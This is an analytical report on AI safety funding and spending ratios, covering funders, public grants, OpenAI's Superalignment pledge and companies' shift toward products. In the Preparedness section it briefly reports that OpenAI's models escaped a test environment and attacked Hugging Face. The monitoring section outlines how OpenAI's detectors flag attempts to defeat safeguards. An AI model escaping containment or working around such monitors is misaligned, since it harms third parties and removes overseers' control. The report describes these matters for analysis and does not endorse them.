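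The chief executive of the company that runs the round acknowledged delays, confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and said the company had declined to process some grants that evaluators recommended. The organisers set up a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, then had to clarify that the panel had no veto. They also withdrew one recommendation after the announcement because of the recipient's public statements. The published total fell by about $1.4 million in two weeks, and the fund warned of further changes. A published list of recommendations may therefore differ from what people receive.

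Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses a redesigned version of the same process and hopes to hold a funding round every month. The first round grew from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz are again among the donors.

Some funders don't appear in the table. FLI made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. Frontier AI companies also pay for some outside research through pooled funds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists put over $10 million into its fund. The fund's latest 11 grantees received more than $5 million, much of it for tests of how AI could help with biological or cyber attacks.

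### How concentrated is the funding?

According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided $409 million of the $566 million total in 2025, or about 72%. In 2026 it is expected to provide $1,000 million of $1,852 million, or about 54%. The other funders' combined contribution is expected to rise more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

Coefficient's share for 2025 is fairly robust. It falls only to 67% if $409 million is replaced with $324 million, the lowest of the conflicting totals. Money missing from the table would matter more. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in that year.

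The fall to 54% is much less certain because it depends on money that other funders had not yet given. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million of the $852 million, and all four figures are estimates, targets or upper limits. If those funders gave half as much as the table shows, Coefficient's share would be about 65%. Forecasts can also be too low, as they were for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons.

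Some of the figures include money for other causes, which adds more uncertainty. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and its work on "reason & democracy". Manifund's $1 billion figure for Coefficient covers catastrophic risks, including pandemics, but Coefficient's September post gives over $1 billion for AI safety, security and field-building alone. If the post is right, the table slightly understates Coefficient's share.

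Double counting matters less. BlueDot's grants overlap with Coefficient's. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.77 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and around $2 million from the closing Long-Term Future Fund went into Lightcone Commons. Astralis and Macroscopic jointly run a roughly $10 million call for proposals, described in the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), and may both count it. Removing BlueDot's entire row and one copy of each of the other three amounts would take about $26 million off the 2026 total and raise Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

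Counting organisations can also hide how few donors there are. Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz is now also a major donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn supports both that fund and Lightcone Commons. A researcher turned down by Coefficient still benefits from being able to apply to either of the others, where new evaluators will consider the application. But all three funders would have less money if Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune and Tallinn's both shrank.

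Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, but he gives no figures. If he is right, a crash in AI company valuations could hit several of the largest safety funders at once, as the FTX collapse and the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets did in 2022.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

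The Long-Term Future Fund closed during this boom. Its grants totaled about $35 million, but it played an outsized role because it made small grants to individuals and new projects. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, according to the *Overview*. The fund gave around $5–6 million a year up to 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025.

In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's outgoing head says that few other funders existed when it started, but several now make many grants. He and his colleagues also thought they could do more good elsewhere. They had mostly evaluated grants part-time alongside other AI safety work, and he doubted that full-time grantmaking would give them the deeper understanding of the field that they wanted.

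Another problem was that the fund was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants the fund's managers liked best were legally awkward for a charity, such as grants to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to political advocacy. The head of the fund found himself avoiding grants that would cause the Centre trouble. He considered the Centre's caution reasonable but didn't want to keep working under it.

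About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million was set aside for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at the same charity. The new fund has a full-time head. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's founders say they will typically make grants below $150,000 and accept applications at any time. They hope to help start new organisations, which they consider scarcer than money.

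Small grants are still available. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. That total is more than the Long-Term Future Fund ever made. Most were for a few thousand dollars, though BlueDot also took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers and now makes grants of up to $200,000.

Small donors lost more than applicants did. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was another option for them. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot apply its evaluation of the old Long-Term Future Fund to the successor, which has a new team and a different scope. Longview advises people who can give at least $1 million a year, and Coefficient seeks partners giving more than $250,000. Small donors therefore have fewer independently evaluated funds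 to choose from, even though the field's income has grown.

### Public money

Governments support AI safety in at least three ways. They give research grants, employ people to test models, and pay regulators to write and enforce rules. Only the grants are directly comparable with most of the philanthropic money described here, but announcements often combine all three.

The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for research on safe AI systems in 2023 and 2024. A quarter of that, $5 million, came from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. A newer US programme, AI Forge, brings together the National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It funds university-led work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, which overlaps heavily with what Coefficient funds. According to Manifund,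 AI Forge's second cycle offered awards of about $1.5 million over one year, with first applications due in November 2026. The number of awards is unclear, so the programme's total can't be calculated reliably.

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, which has since become the AI Security Institute. Most of the institute's best-known work is testing. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but point out that it has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Their budgets pay for a mixture of testing, research and advice to officials, so counting them as research grants would overstate how much outside researchers receive.

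The institute gives research grants through the Alignment Project. In February 2026, the UK government announced more than £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also support the project, along with public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia. Manifund found no published breakdown of the other contributions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total is public money. The total is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026.

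The February announcement promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the project's backers, also has its own programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

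Canada's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research support the Alignment Project, but the amounts are not public. It is even harder to find figures for the European Union and China that separate long-term safety research from other AI spending. An international total of public grants for AI safety research would therefore be mostly guesswork.

Large security budgets can make government support for this research look bigger than it is. In October 2026 the UK published a plan that itemised £621 million of AI spending, including £415 million for four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The four programmes include a £70 million centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and a £60 million national cyber shield. Both may reduce the harm people can do with AI, but neither is a grant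 programme for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

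## How does safety spending compare with spending on AI as a whole?

The ratio of AI spending to safety funding depends mostly on what counts as AI spending. In 2025, investors put about $600 into private AI companies for every dollar that outside funders gave to AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $22 on computing for research for every dollar of that safety funding. Both comparisons use Manifund's estimate that large funders gave $566 million to AI safety that year.

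### Investment, buildings and research

The broadest common measure of AI spending is investment in AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts private investment at $344.7 billion in 2025, up from $151.5 billion in 2024. This figure covers money raised by AI companies that have taken in more than $1.5 million since 2013. Including mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings brings the total to $581.7 billion. Acquisitions make up $214.4 billion of this, but they mostly move money from buyers to previous owners, so they may not pay for any new AI work.

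Even the wider total leaves out most of what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spend on AI. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that it excludes listed companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure.

Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips, covers some of that gap. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans of those four companies for 2026:

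- Amazon: $220 billion
- Google: $195–205 billion
- Microsoft: $170 billion
- Meta: $135–145 billion

The total is $720–740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a fifth company and gives a total of as much as $828 billion.

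These sums cover more than research. The four companies rent much of their capacity to customers and use some of it for search, advertising and office software, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI companies' models.

The closest thing to a research budget is what frontier AI companies spend on developing models. According to Stanford HAI, which uses Epoch AI's data, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, including $8.3 billion for research and development. Most of the rest went on inference, which means running finished models for users. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing, including $4.1 billion for research and development. These figures exclude salaries and are already out of date. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's compute spending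 is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so operating costs were about $17 billion. R&D World puts research and development for the same six months at $9.74 billion. Research and development plus computing and infrastructure would total $18.7 billion, more than all operating costs, so the two figures must overlap, presumably because much of the research budget goes to computing.

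### Why the measures can't be added together

The same dollar can appear in all three measures. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into an AI company, the company spends it on renting computing from a cloud provider, and the provider spends the rent on chips. An investment database records $1 billion, the AI company's accounts record $1 billion of computing costs, and the cloud provider reports $1 billion of capital spending. Adding these up would give $3 billion of AI spending.

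The measures also differ in timing. A data centre built in 2026 will serve research and customers for years, and money raised from investors may not be spent immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. A ratio with fundraising as its denominator would count the full $141 billion as money already spent on AI.

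Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of US private investment in AI in 2025 alone. The ratio of private to government spending is 14 to 1 using these totals, but would be about 168 to 1 using the government's yearly average of $1.7 billion.

### Working out the ratio

The table below compares outside safety funding with five denominators. The safety figures are Manifund's $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Anthropic's 2026 research budget is its first-half figure doubled, which is probably too low because its costs are rising fast.

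| Denominator | AI spending | Dollars of AI spending per dollar of outside safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment in AI, 2025 | $581.7 billion | about 1,030 |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $344.7 billion | about 610 |
| Capital spending by four large companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 390–400 |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | $12.4 billion | about 22 |
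| Anthropic's research and development, 2026 | $19.5 billion | about 11 |

The research rows give the fairest comparison between the effort that goes into understanding AI risks and the effort that goes into building more capable models. They still have two serious problems. They cover only one or two companies, so the true figure for all frontier research is higher, and the research budgets include the companies' own safety work, which should be counted as safety spending. Capital spending is more useful for showing how much the industry has committed to AI, but safety funding doesn't need to match construction spending dollar for dollar.

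Whether safety funding is catching up also depends on which measure of AI spending it is compared with. Coefficient Giving's own figures are the most consistent measure of safety funding, at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. Its commitments slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but private investment grew slightly faster, rising from about 900 to 980 times Coefficient's commitments. Safety funding seems to be gaining a lot of ground on capital spending for data centres, which was roughly 1,500 times Coefficient's commitments in 2024 and would be about 730 times in 2026 if Coefficient's plans hold.

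The change is larger over a longer period. Stanford HAI's chart shows $53.7 billion of corporate investment in 2017, and the Centre for Effective Altruism put total safety spending that year at about $9 million. That is a ratio of almost 6,000 to 1, compared with about 1,030 to 1 in 2025. The two safety estimates come from different people using different methods, but that difference would have to be very large to explain a sixfold change.

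### "10,000 to 1"

The best-known ratio is that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, credits this ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The ratio matches two figures on the page, which are more than $100 billion in company spending on building artificial general intelligence and about $10 million in public-sector spending on safety research.

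$100 billion ÷ $10 million = 10,000

The ratio compares private AI spending with a safety figure that leaves out philanthropy and the companies' own safety teams. The same wiki page estimates all safety research at $250–400 million, which would lower the ratio to between 250 and 400 to 1. It also lists $100 million for the UK's AI institute, ten times its figure for the whole public sector.

The 10,000 to 1 ratio of AI spending to safety spending is now clearly wrong if it covers all safety research. Even at Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion a year for AI capital spending, the ratio would imply less than $100 million in total safety spending, and Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The ratio could still be about right for public research, because company spending has grown as well. With capital spending at $730 billion, governments would need to be spending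 about $73 million a year on safety research, but nobody has a reliable international total.

A 2017 comment in the forum discussion *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* gave a smaller ratio, putting funding for AI research at about 100 times funding for safety research. This may be consistent with the 6,000 to 1 ratio above for the same year, which compares safety spending with AI investment of every kind, not just research. The commenter called it "weird" for only 1% of a project's effort to go on making sure it does what it should.

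### Why company safety budgets are unknown

All of these ratios omit safety spending inside AI companies, which could be large. If Anthropic spent 5% of its research budget on safety, that would come to nearly $1 billion in 2026, more than half of what all the outside funders were expected to give.

Outsiders can't replace the 5% with a real number because the available breakdowns of spending don't list safety separately. Epoch AI has tried to divide spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into four categories: research computing, other computing, staff, and everything else. For Anthropic, where Epoch relied on press reports of the company's projections, it could not separate out staff costs. Similarly, the largest category in Stanford HAI's breakdown of private investment, worth $143.2 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance.

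A company would struggle to calculate its safety spending even if it wanted to. It may train a model to refuse dangerous requests in the same run that makes the model more helpful. An engineer who finds that a model is cheating on programming tasks has found both a safety problem and a product defect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the same difficulty years ago. In a passage quoted in the 2017 forum discussion, Russell argues that civil engineers don't have a separate subject for bridges that stay up, and that AI researchers should think about safety in the same way. If they did, a company that took safety seriously might count its safety spending as ordinary engineering costs, and its budget would look much the same from outside as that of a company that neglected safety.

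Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose their safety spending. The division of computing between teams reveals something about a company's plans, and critics could attack a published percentage. Investors may see heavy safety spending as a cost that competitors don't bear. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read Anthropic's filing closely, thought the company was downplaying how much it would pay for safety. That is one reader's interpretation, but a company selling shares has a reason not to emphasize how expensive restraint could be.

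### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, was given four years to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people.

The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which it could spread over four years. Many people remembered a much larger promise, a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, an amount equal to 20% of one year's spending would be under 7% of the next year's and about 2% of the following year's. Spread evenly over four years, the share would be smaller still. These figures are only illustrations, since OpenAI did not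 say how much computing it had secured, and contracts for future computing might have counted. But OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety's share of its computing fell every year.

By most accounts OpenAI didn't keep this promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his line that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Later in May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20%.

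The evidence is strong enough to conclude that the team got much less computing than it expected, since one of its leaders complained in public and several people gave reporters similar accounts. How much it received is unknown. OpenAI had published neither the total nor a schedule, so outsiders could never have checked whether the pledge was broken. A more useful pledge would have named an amount of computing for each year and someone independent to confirm it.

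### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored, though the amount varies a lot between workloads. This estimate is separate from the earlier 20% pledge.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

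OpenAI requires this monitoring when its more capable models are given tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. It extended the requirement to all inference with tools for Astra, the model that prompted much of the change. The 20% therefore applies to only some of OpenAI's computing, and nobody outside the company knows how much. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of all its computing, the overhead would equal 5% of the total.

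Monitoring is also an operating cost, which OpenAI pays each time a monitored model runs. Superalignment's computing was meant for experiments that might help control systems that did not yet exist. Monitoring may well prevent more harm this year, and it will probably teach researchers something about how models misbehave, but a company could spend billions on it without learning how to align a more capable model.

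Monitoring would cost about $200 million for every $1 billion of inference monitored, more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety research in 2025. Counting monitoring as safety spending could therefore make a company's reported safety budget rise sharply in a year when its research on long-term problems stayed the same.

### Should a third of AI research budgets go to safety?

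In a 2024 article in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton are two of the most cited researchers in AI, and both helped to develop deep learning.

The article argued that companies were racing to build systems that can act on their own while safety research lagged behind. Making models more capable would not by itself solve some of the hardest safety problems. Researchers would still need ways to supervise systems that outperform people, understand what happens inside them, and test for dangerous abilities. The article described devoting a third of the budget to safety as comparable to spending on capabilities, although a company that did exactly that could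 still spend twice as much on capabilities.

The proposal would greatly change the field's finances. A third of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would be $3.2 billion, more than all the outside funders in Manifund's table combined were expected to give in the whole year.

The fraction itself is a judgement about priorities, with no calculation behind it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate what society should spend, and told Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, that the best amount is at least 1% of US gross domestic product. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* sets out the core of his argument. US officials value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If AI creates a risk of that size over the next decade,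 very large spending is justified even if only people alive today count.

One per cent of US output is about $290 billion a year, many times the combined research budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. By Jones's reasoning, a third of company research budgets is too little. But his result depends on how large the risk is and whether extra money would reduce it. Doubling a budget achieves little if there aren't enough good projects or people to spend it on. The post's title is also out of date, because "3 OOMs" (three orders of magnitude) means a factor of 1,000, and $290 billion is about 160 times the outside funding expected in 2026.

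A practical objection to a one-third rule is that a company that moved a third of its researchers and chips to safety while its competitors did not could lose its lead, and with it the money that pays for safety research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this argument about a plan called "Pacing the Frontier", most of which the company would follow only if the whole industry did. This is a good argument for applying the rule to everyone at once, but it doesn't help determine whether a third is the right amount.

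The most important objection to a one-third rule is that companies could meet it by relabeling existing spending, a form of safetywashing. Monitoring, customer privacy, content filters and much ordinary model training could all pass as "safety and ethical use". The rule would need a published definition of what counts, an auditor with access to computing records, and probably a separate minimum for research on future systems.

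Outsiders can't currently check whether OpenAI or Anthropic spends a third of its research budget on safety. The available figures give, at best, the size of the whole research budget, so an outsider can't tell whether a company spends 3% or 30% of it on safety.

### Investors without a product to sell

Investors, as well as philanthropists and companies with products, sometimes fund long-term research. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. Investors gave it $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The $3 billion is more than five times what Manifund's funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

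Safe Superintelligence shows that some investors will fund years of research with no sales, but it is much less clear how much of that research is about safety. The founders said they would advance safety and capabilities together, so the $3 billion can't simply be counted as safety spending. An investment database counts all of it as private investment in AI, but leaving it out of safety spending entirely is not quite right either.

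Unlike donors, investors own part of the company and profit only if it becomes valuable, which gives them a reason to welcome a product earlier than planned. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first funding round in July 2025, before it had released a product. It launched its first product, a tool for customising AI models, that October.

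## Have AI companies moved resources from long-term research to products?

OpenAI and Anthropic have shifted their hiring towards sales, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have moved their researchers closer to product work. The research that lost resources seems to have been mostly exploratory. The evidence that any of these companies has cut its long-term safety research is much weaker, and a lot of it comes from disputed reports about reorganisations.

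### Job adverts

In Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) looked at the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026 and sorted them by type of work. Go-to-market roles were the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. They made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

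Much of the growth was in technical jobs helping customers use AI, such as engineers who build systems inside a client's business. These jobs rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson take this as a sign that customers are struggling to make full use of the AI they have bought.

The study doesn't include an earlier figure for research, so it doesn't show that research's share of openings fell. Some other category's share must have fallen as the share for go-to-market roles grew, but it could have been engineering or administration.

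Even if research's share of jobs did fall, the companies could have been hiring more researchers than before. Suppose a company advertises 200 jobs, 40 of them (20%) in research, and a year later advertises 500 jobs, 60 of them (12%) in research. Research's share has fallen, but the company is advertising 50% more research jobs. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its number of technical jobs was still rising, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own employment study.

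Another reason to be careful with job adverts is that a research team using AI may be doing more work while advertising fewer jobs. The same study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 AI agents directed by employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Junior roles fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to the Chinese report, and about a third of machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI. Sales staff were also closing more deals per person, so it's hard to know whether AI has reduced research or sales hiring more.

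Two other counts help check Epoch AI's figures. For the undated post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay used an AI coding tool to sort job adverts from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), classified 3,156 openings at 25 companies in May 2026.

| Count | Date | Go-to-market share | Research share | Treatment of safety roles |
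|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | Undated | About 40% at both Anthropic and OpenAI | 36% at DeepMind | Alignment is under research, other safety work is with security |
| Denain and Hutcheson | March 2026 | 31% at Anthropic, 28% at OpenAI | 12% at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI | No separate figure |
| *What frontier AI labs are actually building* | May 2026 | About 30% at Anthropic, 29% at OpenAI | 39% at DeepMind, including safety | Separate categories |

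The March and May figures for go-to-market are close, so the rise may have levelled off between those months. Lindsay's 40% is harder to reconcile with them. It may come from a different date or a broader definition, so treating the three counts as one trend would be a mistake.

Only the May count separates safety roles from other jobs. It lists 18 openings in "safety and alignment" at Anthropic, about 4% of the company's total, and another 48 in "trust and safety", which usually means stopping people from misusing a product. Anthropic was also advertising 130 go-to-market jobs, about seven for every safety and alignment opening, or two for every safety opening if trust and safety is included. DeepMind had six safety and alignment openings, about 9% of a much smaller total. The website describes Anthropic's safety hiring as something it must do to sell to large companies and governments,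 but offers no evidence about the company's motives.

DeepMind looks much more focused on research than its rivals, partly because Google's existing sales force sells its models. Only 6% of the DeepMind openings in Lindsay's count were for go-to-market roles. A fair comparison with OpenAI would have to include the Google employees who sell DeepMind's work, and nobody has made that comparison.

Research adverts can also stay up for years. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a site that tracks job boards, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI in August. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher had been open for two years. OpenAI might not have found anyone suitable, or it might have hired several people through each advert. Lindsay reported that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring,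 so either one of these sources is wrong or OpenAI took the alignment advert down and later reposted it with its original date.

### OpenAI's focus on ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term research, and that senior staff had left because of it. The report, which The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, relied on ten current and former employees for its main claim.

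Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing power. Several people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models were often refused it or given too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee said that people outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens. OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

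The report named three people who had left over the change. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model learn from new data without losing its earlier learning. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more staff and computing power. Andrea Vallone led model policy research, and two people familiar with her exit said she had been given an "impossible" job protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had suggested that his team was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

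None of these three cases is about controlling AI systems more capable than today's. Tworek's project was exploratory research on capabilities. Vallone's work was safety research, broadly defined, but it dealt with harm from a product already in use. She later joined Anthropic. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora also felt neglected, according to the report. Those were products, so part of the shift was from one product to another. OpenAI later closed the Sora app.

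OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the report's description. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for most of the company's computing and investment, with hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product. His claim may depend on a broad definition of such research. Epoch AI's data for 2025 suggest that research and development used only about half of OpenAI's computing. If that is right, and Chen meant most of the company's total computing, then nearly all research and development computing would have to count as long-term and foundational, including work to improve the next language model.

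Ten people are a small sample, and someone whose project lost its funding has more reason than most to talk to a reporter. Still, the complaints about computing power are specific, and Chen's published reply didn't address them. OpenAI probably did narrow its research towards language models, but it's less clear whether it did so for commercial reasons. In Tworek's case, people familiar with the dispute said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with his approach and thought the existing kind of model was more promising, which could have led even a company with no products to make the same choice.

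### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

OpenAI also ended its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's main job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, not to do technical research on aligning AI, as its name might suggest. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist but had left the company by July, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Closing the team may have weakened advocacy for the mission inside the company, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI cut safety research.

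OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

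In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mostly on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is at least as long-term as his previous work.

Critics had good reasons to worry about the reported change. It came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With the work divided, there may be no group that sees all the risks together, and outsiders may find it harder to tell who decided a model was safe enough to release. The Next Web also gives the case for the change, which is that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, and dividing the team puts its members next to the engineers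 who can fix the problems. Someone at OpenAI still had the authority to slow development after the reported breakup, because in early August the company slowed work on its next model over the model's cyber capabilities.

An organisation chart is a poor measure of how much work people are doing. Suppose a company moves its ten-person risk team into four other teams. Its effort on risk stays the same if all ten continue that work full-time, but halves if each now spends half the week getting products ready for launch, even though the company still employs all ten. A reorganisation does show who reports to whom, and perhaps who can object to a release. To measure effort, an outsider would need to know the team's full-time equivalents and computing budget before and after the change, which neither account of Preparedness includes.

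Repeated reorganisations are more worrying than a single one because long projects are hard to finish when teams keep changing. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024. The Financial Times reported that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

Senior departures are weaker evidence. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams left in the summer of 2026. But the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and the executive in charge of applications also left or stepped down that summer. One of Axios's sources called the changes an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Because both safety and commercial leaders left at about the same time, the departures alone don't show which work OpenAI values more.

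### Google and Meta

Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Google said one team with shared computing power would make faster progress. Two years later, CNBC investigated the results and described the combined group as leading development of Google's AI products, in an article Newsio reposted as *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. In a February 2025 memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that the "final race" to human-level AI had begun and that the company needed "lots of ideas that we can test quickly".

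In his memo, Brin favours research that produces useful results soon. But Google merged two groups of researchers, and no published figure shows that it then employed fewer of them or gave them less computing power for exploratory work. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found DeepMind advertising nine jobs in robotics, work that is unlikely to improve a chatbot quickly.

Meta is a clearer case. It set up its Fundamental AI Research unit, FAIR, in 2013 to work on the kind of hard problems that universities usually take on, and small teams there could pursue projects that might fail. Starting in late 2022, Meta laid off 21,000 people, nearly a quarter of its workforce, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called 2023 the "year of efficiency". Former employees told CNBC that managers then directed FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams.

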